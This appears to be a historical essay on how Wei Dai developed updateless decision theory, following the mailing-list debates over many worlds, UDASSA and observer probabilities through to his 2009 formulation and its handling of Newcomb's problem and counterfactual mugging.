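In early 2003 members discussed whether belief in many worlds should ever change what a person does. Finney gave an example in which it might. Before a coin toss, you choose whether you will receive an apple or an orange for each result. You slightly prefer apples. In a single universe, you should choose an apple for both results. If both results will occur and you strongly value diversity, you might choose an apple for heads and an orange for tails. You enjoy the fruit a little less on average but are glad that your experiences in the two worlds differ. Finney noted that this requires preferences about relations between worlds as well as conditions in each one. In June 2002 he had argued that values across separate universes can only add, so he had moved close to Dai's view.

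Tim May, who had retired from Intel and knew Dai and Finney from the Cypherpunks list, saw no use for such preferences. He made the best choices he could in the only universe he would ever have contact with, and assumed that his counterparts did the same in theirs. Dai answered that he was asking what rationality permits, not how May made his own choices. A "local optimizer", who cares only about his own branch, is a special case of a "global optimizer", whose utility function may cover all branches. Dai saw no reason to forbid the general case, so he wanted a decision theory that allows it.

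May (2003), in *Quantum Decision Theory*, replied that causal decision theory supplies the reason, since an act in one branch cannot cause anything in another. He was addressing a version of the argument in which Alice occasionally picks the smaller reward, hoping that other Alices will do the same and make the multiverse more diverse. May considered this the fallacy of choosing an act because it would be good news. He granted that Alice might become a more interesting person by sometimes doing the unexpected, but that would not require other worlds.

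May's objection has some force in Alice's case, if her world has already separated from the others. It does not apply to Finney's fruit example, because the choice there comes before the toss and so causes the outcome in both branches in the ordinary way. A causal decision theorist can therefore take both branches into account.

May also pointed out that the many-worlds interpretation makes the same experimental predictions as its rivals. If Dai's theory produced different results for reasons other than people's beliefs, he said, it would be the first way to test the interpretation by experiment. But Finney's chooser expects the same tosses as everyone else, and acts differently only because of what she believes and values. May had excluded such effects because a belief can change behaviour without being true. That is correct, but a decision theory is supposed to specify how an agent should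 act given its beliefs, so excluding these effects leaves out most of the subject.

### An altruist who does not update

The following month, a discussion on the Extropians list led Dai to a stranger conclusion. Yudkowsky had suggested that the usual probabilities still hold under an all-universes view for two kinds of people. The "egoist-temporalist" tries to control the future of his own timeline. The "altruist-Platonist" cares about the relative frequency of good and bad experiences across a timeless reality, and sees those frequencies as correlated with the output of a computation that occurs in many places.

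On 11 February Dai disagreed about the probabilities. Suppose a printout shows you the millionth binary digit of pi, but the computer gives the wrong digit in 1 per cent of the branches of the multiverse. You see a 0 and have to guess the true digit, with a reward for a correct guess and a punishment of about the same size for a wrong one.

Both kinds of people guess 0, for different reasons. The egoist begins with a probability of 0.5 that the digit is 0 and updates it to 0.99 when he sees the printout. The altruist keeps it at 0.5. He reasons that if the digit is 0, people with 99 per cent of his original measure m are looking at a 0, and if it is 1, only 1 per cent are. Guessing 0 is therefore worth

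0.5 × U(0.99m people rewarded) + 0.5 × U(0.01m people punished).

If he also changed the probabilities to 0.99 and 0.01, he would count the evidence twice, once in his belief and again in the number of people his choice affects. Dai said that the double counting would not change the guess here but would matter in other situations.

Different stakes produce such a situation. Let only the people who see a 0 have the option to bet on it, winning 1 if they are right and losing 200 if they are wrong. The results are:

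| | Calculation | Value of betting |
|---|---|---|
| Egoist who updates | 0.99 × 1 − 0.01 × 200 | −1.01 |
| Altruist who does not update | 0.5 × 0.99m × 1 − 0.5 × 0.01m × 200 | −0.505m |
| Altruist who updates | 0.99 × 0.99m × 1 − 0.01 × 0.01m × 200 | about +0.96m |

Only the altruist who updates accepts the bet. Before seeing the printout, he would have valued a policy of betting on a 0 at −0.505m and rejected it.

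Yudkowsky (2003) replied the same evening that an altruist can update safely if he distinguishes global facts from local ones. Seeing a 0 does not change the fact that 99 per cent of observers see the true digit. If everyone guesses the digit he sees, 0.99m people receive the reward and 0.01m the punishment, whether the digit is 0 or 1. The altruist can therefore expect this outcome with probability 1.

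His calculation is correct for Dai's example. It evaluates a policy for both possible printouts, and the probability of the digit cancels out because the policy has the same result whichever digit is true. In the bet with unequal stakes, the probability does not cancel out, because the policy gains 0.99m if the digit is 0 and loses 2m if it is 1. An altruist who uses his updated probabilities will accept this bet when he should refuse it.

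In February 2001 Dai had left updating out of his procedure without comment. Now he said that, for an altruist of this kind, evidence from the world should not change the probabilities of mathematical statements. The altruist learns from it only what his present measure is, and how many people he can affect, under each mathematical assumption. Dai found this "weird and interesting", and was not sure that any human could reason this way in daily life.

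## Agents as parts of mathematical structures, 2005–2007

Dai's framework of August 2002 required an agent to assign a probability to each observer-moment it might be at. In March 2006 he described a shorter procedure that doesn't use these probabilities. In *proper behavior for a mathematical substructure*, Dai (2006) asked whether physical existence differs from mathematical existence, and suggested considering how a part of a mathematical structure should make decisions. Tegmark had described observers as "self-aware substructures". According to the *Timeline of decision theory*, Dai later called this message "a 2006 proto-UDT".

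An ideal decision, he wrote, has five steps:

1. Work out which mathematical structure is "me", meaning my current observer-moment.
2. Find the structures that contain me.
3. Decide which of them I care about.
4. For each option, deduce what would follow in each of those structures if I took it.
5. Take the option whose consequences, over all the structures, I like best.

Dai acknowledged that each step might be impossible for natural human beings. He asked whether anyone disagreed that an AI, or a person with computational aids, should strive for this.

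The gardener who has heard a forecast of no frost could use this method to decide whether to cover her seedlings. Her present state of mind occurs in some structures where the night stays mild and in others where it freezes. The forecast matters only because it limits which structures contain that state. Suppose her concern for the mild structures has a total weight of 0.72 and her concern for the frosty ones 0.02. These weights equal the original probabilities of getting this forecast with a mild night and with a frosty one. Leaving the seedlings open is worth 0.72 × 100 = 72, and covering them is worth 0.74 × 90 = 66.6. She leaves them open, as she would after updating, but without working out how likely frost now is.

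Dai argued that a difference between physical and mathematical existence would not affect this procedure. An agent might decide in step 3 to care only about structures that physically exist, but Dai asked how it could know which ones do, since all the candidates contain the agent in exactly the same state. Even if it found out, he saw no reason why it could not care about the others too.

An agent that cannot tell which structures are physical may still think some are more likely to be physical than others. If it cares only about physical structures, and gives A a 90 per cent chance of being physical and B a 10 per cent chance, it will weight A nine times as heavily as B. This agent follows the five steps, but the distinction between physical and non-physical structures still matters to it. Dai's argument shows only that an agent can follow the steps without drawing that distinction. A member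 who signed himself Tom asked why a question about the basic nature of reality should involve caring and preference. He had a point, since a distinction can be real without affecting a decision.

### Can an agent deduce its own decision?

Brent Meeker replied within two hours that the procedure seemed to assume a dualism, in which the agent is a mathematical structure but also stands outside that structure, caring and making decisions.

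Dai answered that the agent is a structure that cares and makes decisions. He guessed that Meeker was worried because an agent that really treated itself as a mathematical structure could apparently deduce its decision like any other mathematical fact and skip the five steps. Dai argued that this is impossible. If there were a method for predicting one's own decisions, somebody could build an AI that applies the method to itself and does the opposite of what the method predicts. He concluded that an agent can know its decision only by making it.

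The argument resembles Alan Turing's proof that no program can tell, for every program, whether it will eventually halt. It shows that no method of self-prediction works for every agent that can run it and act on the result. Some agents could still predict themselves. For example, an AI that doesn't try to defy its own predictions could deduce that it will take an umbrella, and then take one. To make Dai's conclusion hold for a particular agent, its designer could add a rule that if the agent ever proves it will take some option, it takes a different one. As long as its proofs are sound, the agent will never find such a proof. An outsider could still predict the agent, as in Newcomb's problem, provided that the agent does not see the prediction.

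The argument also leaves step 4 unexplained. Suppose an agent can take $5 or $10 and will in fact take the $10. "The agent takes the $5" is then false in the structure, and in standard logic an "if" statement with a false condition is true whatever follows the "then". "If I take the $5, I will receive a million" and "if I take the $5, I will have $5" are therefore both true. Because the agent does not know its own choice, it cannot dismiss taking the $5 as impossible, but this does not determine which of the two statements it should rely on. In 2002 Dai had used consequence functions for this purpose without saying where they come from. In 2006 he wrote only that the agent should "deduce the consequences".

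Dai knew that a theory of such reasoning was lacking. In September 2005, on the SL4 mailing list, Yudkowsky had told him about attempts to drop the assumption of logical omniscience, under the heading of "impossible possible worlds", and said he was working on the problem himself. Dai (2005) answered in *mathematical reasoning* that this research had produced little beyond a formalism. It did not explain how people reason informally about mathematics and come to believe things they have not proved. An agent would need such beliefs for step 4, because it could rarely prove what follows from its choice.

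Marchal objected to the earlier steps. He wrote that nobody can identify the structure corresponding to their own first-person experience. A person might hit on the right third-person description, but only "by guess and chance", and infinitely many structures would contain it. In Marchal's view, if a mind is a computation, the physical world emerges from the many mathematical histories that a person cannot tell apart. He thought one would have to derive the laws of physics from this before using Dai's procedure. With that condition, he accepted the five steps as an ideal, and he agreed with Dai that physical existence is not needed as a separate ingredient.

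Identifying oneself is less of a problem for an AI, which can hold a copy of its own program, though Marchal would presumably deny that the copy captures the AI's experience. The infinite number of structures is a bigger problem. Step 5 requires an overall preference, and an agent that forms one by adding up consequences needs weights with a finite total. The universal distribution provides such weights, but Dai had been publicly questioning it since the previous summer.

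### The aliens' black box

Three days after Finney explained UDASSA to the list, Dai (2005) illustrated a flaw in it with a story in *is induction unformalizable?*. Aliens contact Earth and say that some of the laws of physics are not computable. They offer to sell black boxes that solve the halting problem, answering one question per hour, and supply a free sample. Scientists test it in every way they can think of and find nothing wrong. Many people are ready to buy, but the AI that protects Earth from interstellar fraud forbids it. Its designers programmed it with UDASSA, so it gives such boxes a probability of zero and attributes the sample's correct answers to chance.

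The universal distribution assigns zero probability to the box solving the halting problem, because no program can do so. Bayesian updating cannot raise a probability of zero. People would eventually come to believe that the box works, so Dai concluded that the universal distribution does not fully capture our intuitive notion of learning from experience.

Basing the distribution on a more powerful kind of computer does not fix the flaw. If the machines can solve the ordinary halting problem, the distribution gives zero probability to a box that solves the halting problem for those machines, and the same problem recurs at each higher level. Dai had earlier proposed weighting things by their descriptions in a formal set theory instead of by programs. In a language with n symbols, each description of length l would add n⁻ˡ to an object's weight. This covers much more of mathematics, but it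 still gives zero weight to a device that can decide whether any given statement of set theory is true, because no finite description in the theory defines such a device. In his 2012 post *Open Problems Related to Solomonoff Induction*, Dai bases a similar argument on Alfred Tarski's theorem that a sufficiently strong formal system cannot define truth for its own statements.

The AI researcher Ben Goertzel replied that a finite mind can have no evidence that distinguishes "uncomputable" from "uncomputable with the resources I have", so it should give the two the same probability. His colleague Moshe Looks asked whether the AI would give some probability to a box that works for all programs up to size S.

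Dai agreed that it would, but put the probability at about 2⁻ˢ. Knowing which programs up to S bits long will halt is equivalent to knowing the first S bits of Chaitin's Omega, the probability that a random program halts. Those bits are incompressible, so the shortest program that prints them is about S bits long. Suppose the scientists have established that the box works for every program up to some size, however large. The AI still gives only a 2⁻¹⁰⁰ chance, less than one in 10³⁰, that it works for programs 100 bits longer. A person would be far more confident, and as S grows, the person's probability would level off above zero while the AI's would keep falling. Goertzel accepted this but blamed the particular formalization of induction. He did not think it showed that induction has no formalization.

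Finney defended the AI. He argued that a real halting box would need to contain an actual infinity, and that our resistance to infinities comes from mathematics more than from observation. Even a trick that required enormous but finite resources would be easier to believe in, he thought. He concluded that anyone who accepts the universal distribution should regard a universe with genuine boxes as impossible, like a formula that is both true and false. In his view, evidence for or against the distribution should come from mathematics and logic, not from experiments. Finney was consistent, but he accepted that no experience could ever change the AI's mind, which Dai thought unacceptable. Finney also admitted that the arbitrary choice of machine was "a major flaw".

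A better defence came four years later, when Dai (2009), in *Berry's Paradox and universal distribution*, returned to the problem and asked how people or an AI should deal with uncertainty without such a distribution. Yudkowsky answered that the universal distribution does not assume a computable universe. It is meant to do as well as any computable way of assigning probabilities, and people presumably reason in a computable way even about uncomputable things. For example, suppose nobody has ever seen a program stop after the box indicated that it would run forever. A simple program can predict that this pattern will continue. The universal distribution includes this program among its predictors, so with enough evidence it will give much the same forecasts.

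That is a good answer if the distribution is only used to predict observations. It helps UDASSA less, because UDASSA also uses the distribution to assign weight to universes and observers. A universe with a genuine box would then get no weight, and its observers would get weight only from programs that imitate their experiences.

### Ninety-one copies and one payment

On 26 September 2007 Dai posted two messages explaining why he had given up UDASSA, in which he discussed the two halves of the name separately. The "absolute self-selection assumption" (ASSA) is the idea that you should regard your current observer-moment as a random draw from all observer-moments, weighted by measure.

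Dai (2007) argued against ASSA with a thought experiment in *against UD+ASSA, part 1*. A mad scientist has destroyed your brain while scanning it and now runs you as a computer simulation. You cannot escape, but you can win financial support for your spouse and children. The scientist throws a fair ten-sided die, numbered 0 to 9. If it shows 0, he makes 90 more copies of you. You then guess whether it shows 0. All the copies are identical and deterministic, so they give the same answer.

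There are ten equally weighted universes, one for each side of the die. The universe where the die shows 0 contains 91 copies of you, and the other nine contain one each. Under ASSA, you therefore have a 91 per cent chance of being in the universe where the die shows 0, which suggests that you should answer "yes". Dai would answer "no", because his family then receives support in nine universes instead of one. The number of copies does not matter to him because it does not affect the outcome he cares about.

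He thought ASSA appeals to us because nobody can copy minds yet. Without copying, the measure of your observer-moment is strictly proportional to the measure of the outcomes your decision affects, so it makes no difference which measure you use.

Stathis Papaioannou replied that Dai's reasoning concerned a part of the multiverse that the scientist does not duplicate. If the scientist duplicated the family too, or if the prize benefited only the copies, the answer could change. Dai's rule can accommodate this, because the universe with 0 would then contain more outcomes to care about. Youness Ayaita agreed with Dai and suggested that each problem needs its own measure over observer-moments. ASSA and its rivals address "What will I experience next?", which is only one of the things a person may want to know.

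Finney asked what would happen if the copies diverged for hours or days before answering. There would then be 91 different people in one case and a single person in the other, and he found it compelling to think that you are in the larger group. Yet you would still give the answer that best helps your family. He argued that if people ignore even a probability they find compelling, ignoring it here cannot show that the probability is wrong. Dai replied that this was his point: "we end up ignoring it, so why bother?"

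Given Finney's objection, the example shows that a decision-maker can do without the probability of being a particular observer, but not that there is no such probability or that ASSA is false. Someone who accepts ASSA can keep the 91 per cent and still answer "no". In the universe with 0, the 91 copies win one payment between them, so each can claim credit for 1/91 of it. "Yes" is then worth 0.91 × 1/91 = 0.01 and "no" is worth 0.09 × 1 = 0.09, which is Dai's ratio of one to nine. After Dai reposted the messages on LessWrong in *UDT2 and against UD+ASSA*, a commenter made the similar point that the payment comes once per universe, not once per copy.

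Another commenter on the repost doubted that the full UDASSA proposal gives 91 per cent. If picking out one copy takes extra bits, as it may in Bostrom's coin toss, the 91 copies together have only as much weight as one person, and the chance of 0 stays at 10 per cent. Nobody has settled whether picking out a copy does take extra bits, so the example is a clear case against counting each copy as a full person but a less certain one against UDASSA.

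### Against any single measure

Dai (2007), in *against UD+ASSA, part 2*, gave four arguments against an objective measure:

- There are infinitely many universal Turing machines, and each has its own universal distribution. Nobody knows what could justify choosing one of them.
- Computation is a small part of mathematics. Unless we are sure that nothing uncomputable exists, our decisions should allow for it, so we need a measure that gives it some weight.
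- The set-theoretic measure covers more, but someone has to choose the set theory, and some things that might exist may not be sets at all.
- Without ASSA, there is no sampling of observers and so no need for an objective measure to sample from. What matters is the measure of the outcomes that a decision affects. This can be subjective, since it can represent how much a person cares about them.

Dai's first three arguments show that he had no good candidate for an objective measure, but a better one might have turned up. His last argument doesn't depend on whether anyone could find one, but it does depend on the die example. If that example shows only that people can make decisions without the probability of being an observer, then they can do without an objective measure only when making decisions. Someone who wants the measure to explain why the world is orderly still needs it, as Finney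 had said in 2001.

Replacing the objective measure with a caring measure also leaves a difficulty. The choice of machine no longer needs a justification, because it can be part of what the agent values. But the agent still has to represent its values in some language, and according to the 2005 argument, that language cannot describe every possible world.

Dai considered UDASSA a stepping stone to a more general kind of rationality, which looked so alien that he was not sure any living person could practise it. He worried that people might program UDASSA into an AI, which could then never accept anything uncomputable, whatever it observed. Marchal replied that even the simple standard axioms of arithmetic are enough to show that uncomputable things must exist. His reply does not resolve this worry, because an AI could prove that uncomputable functions exist and still give zero probability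 to the existence of a box that computes one.

### Living in every universe at once

A month later Nelson (2007), in *What are the consequences of UD+ASSA?*, objected to UDASSA on moral grounds. He cited an example of Yudkowsky's in which a believer spends resources building a unique arrow that points at himself, because the arrow makes him easier to find and so raises his measure. Dai did not think the example was devastating. He said it implies that you would like an arrow if all else is equal, but that the resources might do more good elsewhere.

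Rolf Nelson nevertheless valued UDASSA as an explanation of why we should expect an orderly world. He described three kinds of universe that fit everything we had seen by October 2007. The first follows the known laws of physics until 1 November and different laws after that. The second continues to follow the known laws. The third is a uniform gas in which a random fluctuation has briefly produced something like our surroundings. Nelson thought we were almost certainly in the second, and asked what justifies this mathematically.

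Dai advised ignoring the odds. He considered himself to be living in all three universes and took into account the consequences of his choices in each. He would still act as if he lived only in the lawful one, because he did not care much about the others. He said they were too arbitrary, and that he could defend this judgment by citing their high algorithmic complexity, meaning that even the shortest programs that produce them are long.

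This defence works for the universe that changes its laws, because that universe needs a longer program. But the gas universe may be very simple. Specifying where in it the fluctuation occurs takes many bits, and UDASSA counts those bits as part of an observer's description. So Dai's concern for universes seems to have stayed close to the universal distribution he had just rejected, though he now used it to describe his values rather than reality.

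Nelson asked whether caring about universes in this way differs from giving them odds. Dai said the two are almost equivalent and named two exceptions. One was the die example. The other was a person who ranks outcomes in universes A and B as follows, from best to worst:

1. an apple in A and an orange in B
2. an orange in A and an apple in B
3. apples in both
4. oranges in both

No assignment of weights and separate utilities can produce this ranking. The second outcome beats apples in both universes, so replacing the apple in A with an orange would have to be an improvement. The first outcome also beats apples in both, so the same would hold for B. Oranges in both would then rank first, but this person ranks them last. Finney's fruit example of 2003 had involved a similar taste for diversity. Dai saw nothing irrational in such a ranking for someone who believes that both universes exist,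 and step 5 of his 2006 procedure allows it because the agent compares whole sets of consequences.

### The parts in place by 2007

Most of the ideas in the August 2009 theory had appeared on the list by then, though never all in one message:

| Part of the theory | State by 2007 |
|---|---|
| One choice for all instances of the agent | Present in February 2001, and in the July 2002 exchange on identical programs |
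| No need for the probability of being a particular observer | Present in February 2001, dropped in August 2002, back in 2006 and 2007 |
| Weights that express concern for universes | Present in December 2001 and again in 2007 |
| Preferences over the whole collection of universes | Present from 2001 |
| Original probabilities kept after an observation | Stated in February 2003, but only for an altruist's beliefs about mathematics |
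| A choice that the agent cannot deduce in advance | Present in August 2002 and March 2006 |
| An agent defined as a program with inputs and outputs | Missing from the 2006 procedure |
| A component that judges unproved mathematical statements | Missing, though Dai had identified the need |

The last component, the "mathematical intuition module" of the 2009 post, was still a placeholder. Defining the agent as a program mattered more. In the 2006 procedure, a structure counts only if it contains the agent's current observer-moment. Suppose somebody in another universe predicts the agent by proving a theorem about its program, without running it. That universe may not contain the observer-moment, in which case step 2 leaves it out, even though what happens there depends on the agent's output. An agent that works out what follows if its program returns a certain output can take that universe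 into account.

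## The formulation of updateless decision theory, 2009

Dai completed the theory on LessWrong, the site Yudkowsky started in February 2009. Its members were discussing problems in which somebody predicts an agent's choice and rewards the agent accordingly, a subject the mailing list had touched on only briefly. Judging by its title in the *Timeline of Wei Dai publications*, Dai's first post there, on 7 April, compared Newcomb's problem with the prisoner's dilemma.

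### Newcomb's problem and the standard theories

In Newcomb's problem, which Finney had raised on the list in 2002, you can take either a closed box alone or both it and a clear box containing $1,000. The closed box holds $1 million if a predictor expected you to take it alone, and is otherwise empty. Suppose the predictor is right 99 per cent of the time. An evidential decision theorist treats her choice as evidence of what the predictor foresaw, so she values the closed box alone at 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000 and both boxes at 0.01 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $11,000. A causal decision theorist takes both boxes because their contents are already fixed, and she usually leaves with only $1,000.

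She would choose differently if she could bind herself before the predictor examined her. Binding herself to take one box would then cause the million to be there, so causal decision theory itself recommends it. *Updateless Decision Theory*, an article on LessWrong's wiki, calls this kind of conflict between earlier and later choices "dynamic inconsistency". The article focuses on AI, since a system with this flaw has a reason to rewrite itself, which is risky.

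Gary Drescher's *Good and Real*, published in May 2006, was one of two attempts to repair the standard theories that formed the background to updateless decision theory in 2009. Drescher argued that an agent in a deterministic world can sensibly act for the sake of something its act does not cause, such as the million in the box. Dai's August 2009 post does not mention the book, but Drescher joined the discussion. The *Timeline of decision theory* records that he proposed his own theory in a LessWrong comment a week after the post.

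The other was Yudkowsky's timeless decision theory (TDT), in which an agent chooses as if it were determining the output of the computation it carries out. Yudkowsky had described TDT only in scattered remarks, and one commenter on Dai's post complained that people kept mentioning it "as though it refers to something real" when nobody could read it. Yudkowsky published a post on its ingredients on 19 August, six days after Dai's post, and a full paper in 2010.

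### Counterfactual mugging

Vladimir Nesov, a LessWrong member, introduced a harder problem on 19 March 2009. A reliable predictor called Omega tosses a fair coin. If it lands heads, Omega asks you for $100. If it lands tails, Omega gives you $10,000, but only if it predicts that you would have paid after heads. You learn all this when the coin has already landed heads and Omega is asking for the money. (Nesov had heads and tails the other way round, but Dai's August post uses this version.)

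Before the toss, the expected value of being a person who pays is 0.5 × $10,000 − 0.5 × $100 = $4,950. After heads, paying only loses you $100, so causal decision theory recommends refusing. Evidential decision theory also recommends refusing, although it succeeds in Newcomb's problem, where your choice is evidence about a box you have not opened. Here you have seen the coin, so you know that you can't get the $10,000.

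Both theories can favour paying if the agent has to commit earlier. According to the wiki article, an evidential agent will usually commit at any time before it sees the coin, because it regards its decision as correlated with Omega's prediction. A causal agent will commit only before Omega examines it, because it cannot influence the prediction after that.

Either theory can also recommend paying after heads if Omega predicts you by running a simulation. You might be the simulation, and your answer would then earn the real you $10,000. Finney had used the same idea for Newcomb's problem in 2002. But it requires you to estimate how likely you are to be the simulation, and the list's members had never agreed on how to do that. It also gives you no reason to pay if Omega makes its prediction by proving a theorem about you, because then there is no simulation.

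### The vaccine buttons

On 7 June 2009, Dai brought the list's questions about observers to LessWrong in *indexical uncertainty and the Axiom of Independence*. Indexical uncertainty is uncertainty about where or when you are in the world, as opposed to what the world is like. The Axiom of Independence is one of the assumptions behind expected utility theory. It says that for any A, B and C and any probability p, you prefer A to B if and only if you prefer

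pA + (1 − p)C to pB + (1 − p)C.

Under the independence axiom, if you prefer an apple to an orange, you should also prefer a coin toss that wins you an apple or $5 to one that wins you an orange or $5. The axiom lets an agent evaluate the consequences of an act in each possible state separately and then average them. Dai thought this reasonable for uncertainty about the state of the world, because only one possible world is actual, and what would happen in the others should not affect what you want in this one.

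He doubted that it works for uncertainty about location, and gave an example. Somebody copies you while you sleep, and you and the copy wake in identical rooms with three buttons. Button A gives you vaccine A and button B gives you vaccine B. Button C gives you vaccine A if you are the original and vaccine B if you are the copy. You want at least one of you to receive an effective vaccine, so you should press C.

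Suppose one of the two vaccines works and nobody knows which. If you both press A, there is a 50 per cent chance that you are both immune and a 50 per cent chance that neither of you is. If you both press C, one of you is certain to be immune. But described by its effect on the person who presses it, button C is just an even chance of getting vaccine A or vaccine B. The axiom implies that such a lottery cannot be better than both of its prizes. If A is at least as good as B, replacing the half chance of B with another half chance of A cannot make the lottery worse. A person who describes the buttons this way therefore has no reason to prefer C, although C is the best button.

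The alternative is to describe each button by what happens to both people. Pressing C then means "one of us gets A and the other gets B", which is the same outcome for the original and the copy. This removes the conflict with the axiom, but it also leaves no use for the probability of being the original. Dai concluded that "probability of being at a location" needs a new meaning, based on some role in an extended decision theory. Until then, he wrote, it is not completely clear what people are arguing about when they dispute such probabilities.

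Dai had made the main point on the list in July 2002, using an example in which two copies win prizes for their original. The 2009 post does not mention that message. In 2002 he had looked for a Nash equilibrium between the copies, but in the post he treated the two button presses as one choice.

The post also leaves out the all-universes hypothesis. In 2007, Dai had defended to Nelson a preference for different fruit in different universes, which violates the same axiom. But in June 2009 he accepted the axiom for possible worlds and described the conflict within a single world that contains copies, so readers with no interest in other universes could see the problem too.

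### One global strategy

Someone, apparently Nesov, replied on the page that Independence fails for every kind of uncertainty, because agents in different possible worlds can trade. Suppose history forks with equal probability into a world with agent A and a world with agent B. Each agent can produce 10 units of what it values or 15 units of what the other values. (The reply used letters instead of these numbers.) Before the fork, the expected amount for each agent is 5 units if both serve themselves and 7.5 if they serve each other. The writer argued that anyone who accepts the case for paying Omega should accept this trade as well.

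Dai apparently answered by asking what decision theory could handle such cases. The response was that the agent should compare whole strategies, making "only one global decision" that includes every act. An agent uncertain of its location must then choose among strategies that prescribe the same act in situations it cannot tell apart. This idea is close to the policies of the later theory, and it appeared on LessWrong two months before Dai's formulation. Dai remarked that the idea of trade between possible worlds had "fairly radical implications", including a compromise between the preferences of all sufficiently reflective agents in all possible worlds. He asked whether probabilities still had any role.

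Other readers rejected the idea. One denied that possible worlds can trade and advised keeping the $100, because after heads "the game is over". Another wrote out two tasks:

- Enter a program that prints 0 or 1. If it prints 1, you lose $100.
- Enter a program that prints 0 or 1. If it prints 1, you gain $10,000 or lose $100 with equal probability.

The right answers are 0 and 1. In this reader's view, counterfactual mugging seems puzzling only because its description leaves out which task you face. Nesov (again going by context) replied that any decision you could make after seeing the coin is one you could also have made before, as an instruction for what to do if it landed heads. That is true, and it shows that the later choice is part of a policy, but not that an agent who has seen heads should still rank policies by the probabilities it had before the toss. UDT adopts that ranking as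 a rule, and anyone who thinks only the first task describes their situation can consistently refuse to pay.

### A program that chooses its own output

Dai published *Towards a New Decision Theory* on 13 August, explaining that Yudkowsky seemed unlikely to publish TDT soon. Dai asks the reader to imagine being an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code S and a bit string X containing all its memories and sensory data, and it has to return an output string Y. "Run S" does not answer the question of how to choose Y, because the question is what S should be.

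Dai then asks what follows if S, given X, returns Y rather than some other output Z. Most immediately, any program that calls S as a subroutine with input X will receive Y, and one can trace the difference through the rest of the program's run. Dai calls these effects the computational consequences of Y.

Logical consequences form a wider class. If a program never calls S but calls a different subroutine S′ that always returns the same output as S, the choice of output for S still affects that program. S′ might also be more loosely connected to S, returning only the first bit of S's output or agreeing with S on only some inputs.

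Newcomb's problem is a simple example. A program fills the closed box according to a prediction routine, calls S to see which boxes the agent takes, and then counts the money. The effect of S on the box is a computational consequence if the routine runs S, and a logical consequence if the routine runs a rewritten version of S or proves a theorem about S. In each case, if the routine is reliable, the program ends with $1,000,000 when S returns "closed box only" and $1,000 when S returns "both". The agent does not need to ask whether it is the real subject or part of the prediction.

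Dai applies this to the physical world by treating the universe as a program that runs S as a subroutine or, more generally, as a mathematical object with S embedded in it. The AI's designers must translate what they want from the world into preferences about how this program runs. Dai describes doing this faithfully as a major open problem.

The AI may not know which program corresponds to its universe. Dai's solution is to build in a list ⟨P1, P2, P3, …⟩ of all the programs it cares about. An execution history E1 is a record of how P1 runs, E2 a record of how P2 runs, and so on. A utility function U gives a value to each complete list of histories ⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩. If the agent's preferences about one program do not depend on what happens in another, U takes a simpler form:

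U = w1 × u(E1) + w2 × u(E2) + w3 × u(E3) + …

Here u is the value of a single history, and the weights w1, w2, w3 form a probability distribution over the programs. The weights could just as well be a caring measure of the sort Dai proposed in 2001, since the arithmetic is the same. The general form of U can also represent preferences about how histories combine, such as that taste for different fruit.

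When the AI receives X, it considers each possible output Y in turn. A "mathematical intuition" subroutine estimates how the programs would run if S returned Y on X. It gives a probability P_Y to each possible list of histories. The AI then returns the Y for which

Σ P_Y(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩) × U(⟨E1, E2, E3, …⟩)

is highest, with the sum running over all lists of histories. The formula keeps two kinds of uncertainty apart. Uncertainty about which program is the agent's own universe goes into the weights inside U. Uncertainty about what a given program will do, which an agent with logical omniscience would not have, goes into P_Y.

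Dai left much of this provisional. He called the use of expected utility for mathematical uncertainty a placeholder, and he described a search through every output only for simplicity. McAllister (2011) restated the definition more formally in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, with explicit sets of possible inputs and outputs. By then Dai called this version UDT1.

### Predictions without updating

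In the formula, the AI does not revise the weights of the programs after observing X. As with the oracle of 2001, the AI can ignore any program that does not depend on what S returns for X, because such a program adds the same amount to every output's score. A Bayesian would set the probability of such a program to zero and scale up the others until they add up to 1. Scaling multiplies every score by the same number, which does not change their order, so in such cases the two methods choose the same output.

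Dai demonstrated the agreement with an urn example adapted from one of Yudkowsky's posts. The urn contains five red and five white balls. Before each draw, the AI states a probability that the next ball will be red, and its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour that appears. A program takes a number n between 1 and 10! (3,628,800) that encodes the order of the balls, and calls S before each draw with the colours seen so far. The AI's goal is the highest average score over all values of n.

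Suppose S receives the input "red, red". The first two balls are red in 5/10 × 4/9 = 2/9 of the possible orders. In the remaining 7/9, the program never calls S with this input, so its answer there makes no difference. Among the orders that begin with two reds, the next ball is red in 3/8 of cases. If S returns the probability p, the part of the average score that depends on p is

2/9 × [3/8 × log₂ p + 5/8 × log₂(1 − p)].

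This is highest at p = 3/8, the proportion of red balls left in the urn. A Bayesian also gets 3/8, by ruling out the orders that do not fit and dividing by 2/9. The AI skips the division because multiplying the whole expression by 2/9 does not change which p maximizes it.

In Dai's sample run, the AI's predictions begin at 0.5, fall to 0.44 and then to 0.375 as red balls come out, and rise again after two white ones. To an observer, the AI would appear to be learning about the urn, but the program's weights for the possible orders never change. Its predictions change with the input because it has a different best answer for each one.

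Dai added that S could approximate the answer by brute force, generating random functions from histories to predictions, computing the average score of each, and keeping the best. Each function is a whole policy, whereas the formula chooses an output only for the input received. Dai corrected this difference in February 2010.

### Paying Omega

The two methods come apart when a program that never gives S the input X still depends on what S would return for X. Counterfactual mugging has this structure. Dai wrote it as a short program that takes the result of the coin toss and starts the AI with a balance of $100:

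- After heads, the program calls S with the input "heads". If S returns "give $100", the balance falls by $100.
- After tails, the program calls a routine that predicts what S would return for "heads". If the prediction is "give $100", the balance rises by $10,000.

The AI gives each result a weight of 0.5 and values each dollar equally. With a reliable predictor, its options are:

| Output for "heads" | Balance after heads | Balance after tails | Expected balance |
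|---|---|---|---|
| Give $100 | $0 | $10,100 | 0.5 × 0 + 0.5 × 10,100 = $5,050 |
| Refuse | $100 | $100 | 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 100 = $100 |

The AI pays, whereas an AI that updated on the input "heads" would exclude the tails run from the calculation, compare paying $0 with paying $100, and refuse. According to the wiki article, evidential decision theory chooses the act with the highest expected utility given both the act and the observations, while UDT1 "simply drops the observations".

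Dai noted that the AI has to examine the prediction routine and judge how accurate it is. Paying can be the better choice even if the routine is quite poor. Suppose the routine predicts payment with probability *a* if S pays and *b* if S refuses. Paying is then worth 50 + 5,000*a* and refusing is worth 100 + 5,000*b*, so the AI should pay if *a* exceeds *b* by more than 0.01. A routine that is right 51 per cent of the time in both cases is accurate enough, since *a* − *b* is then 0.02.

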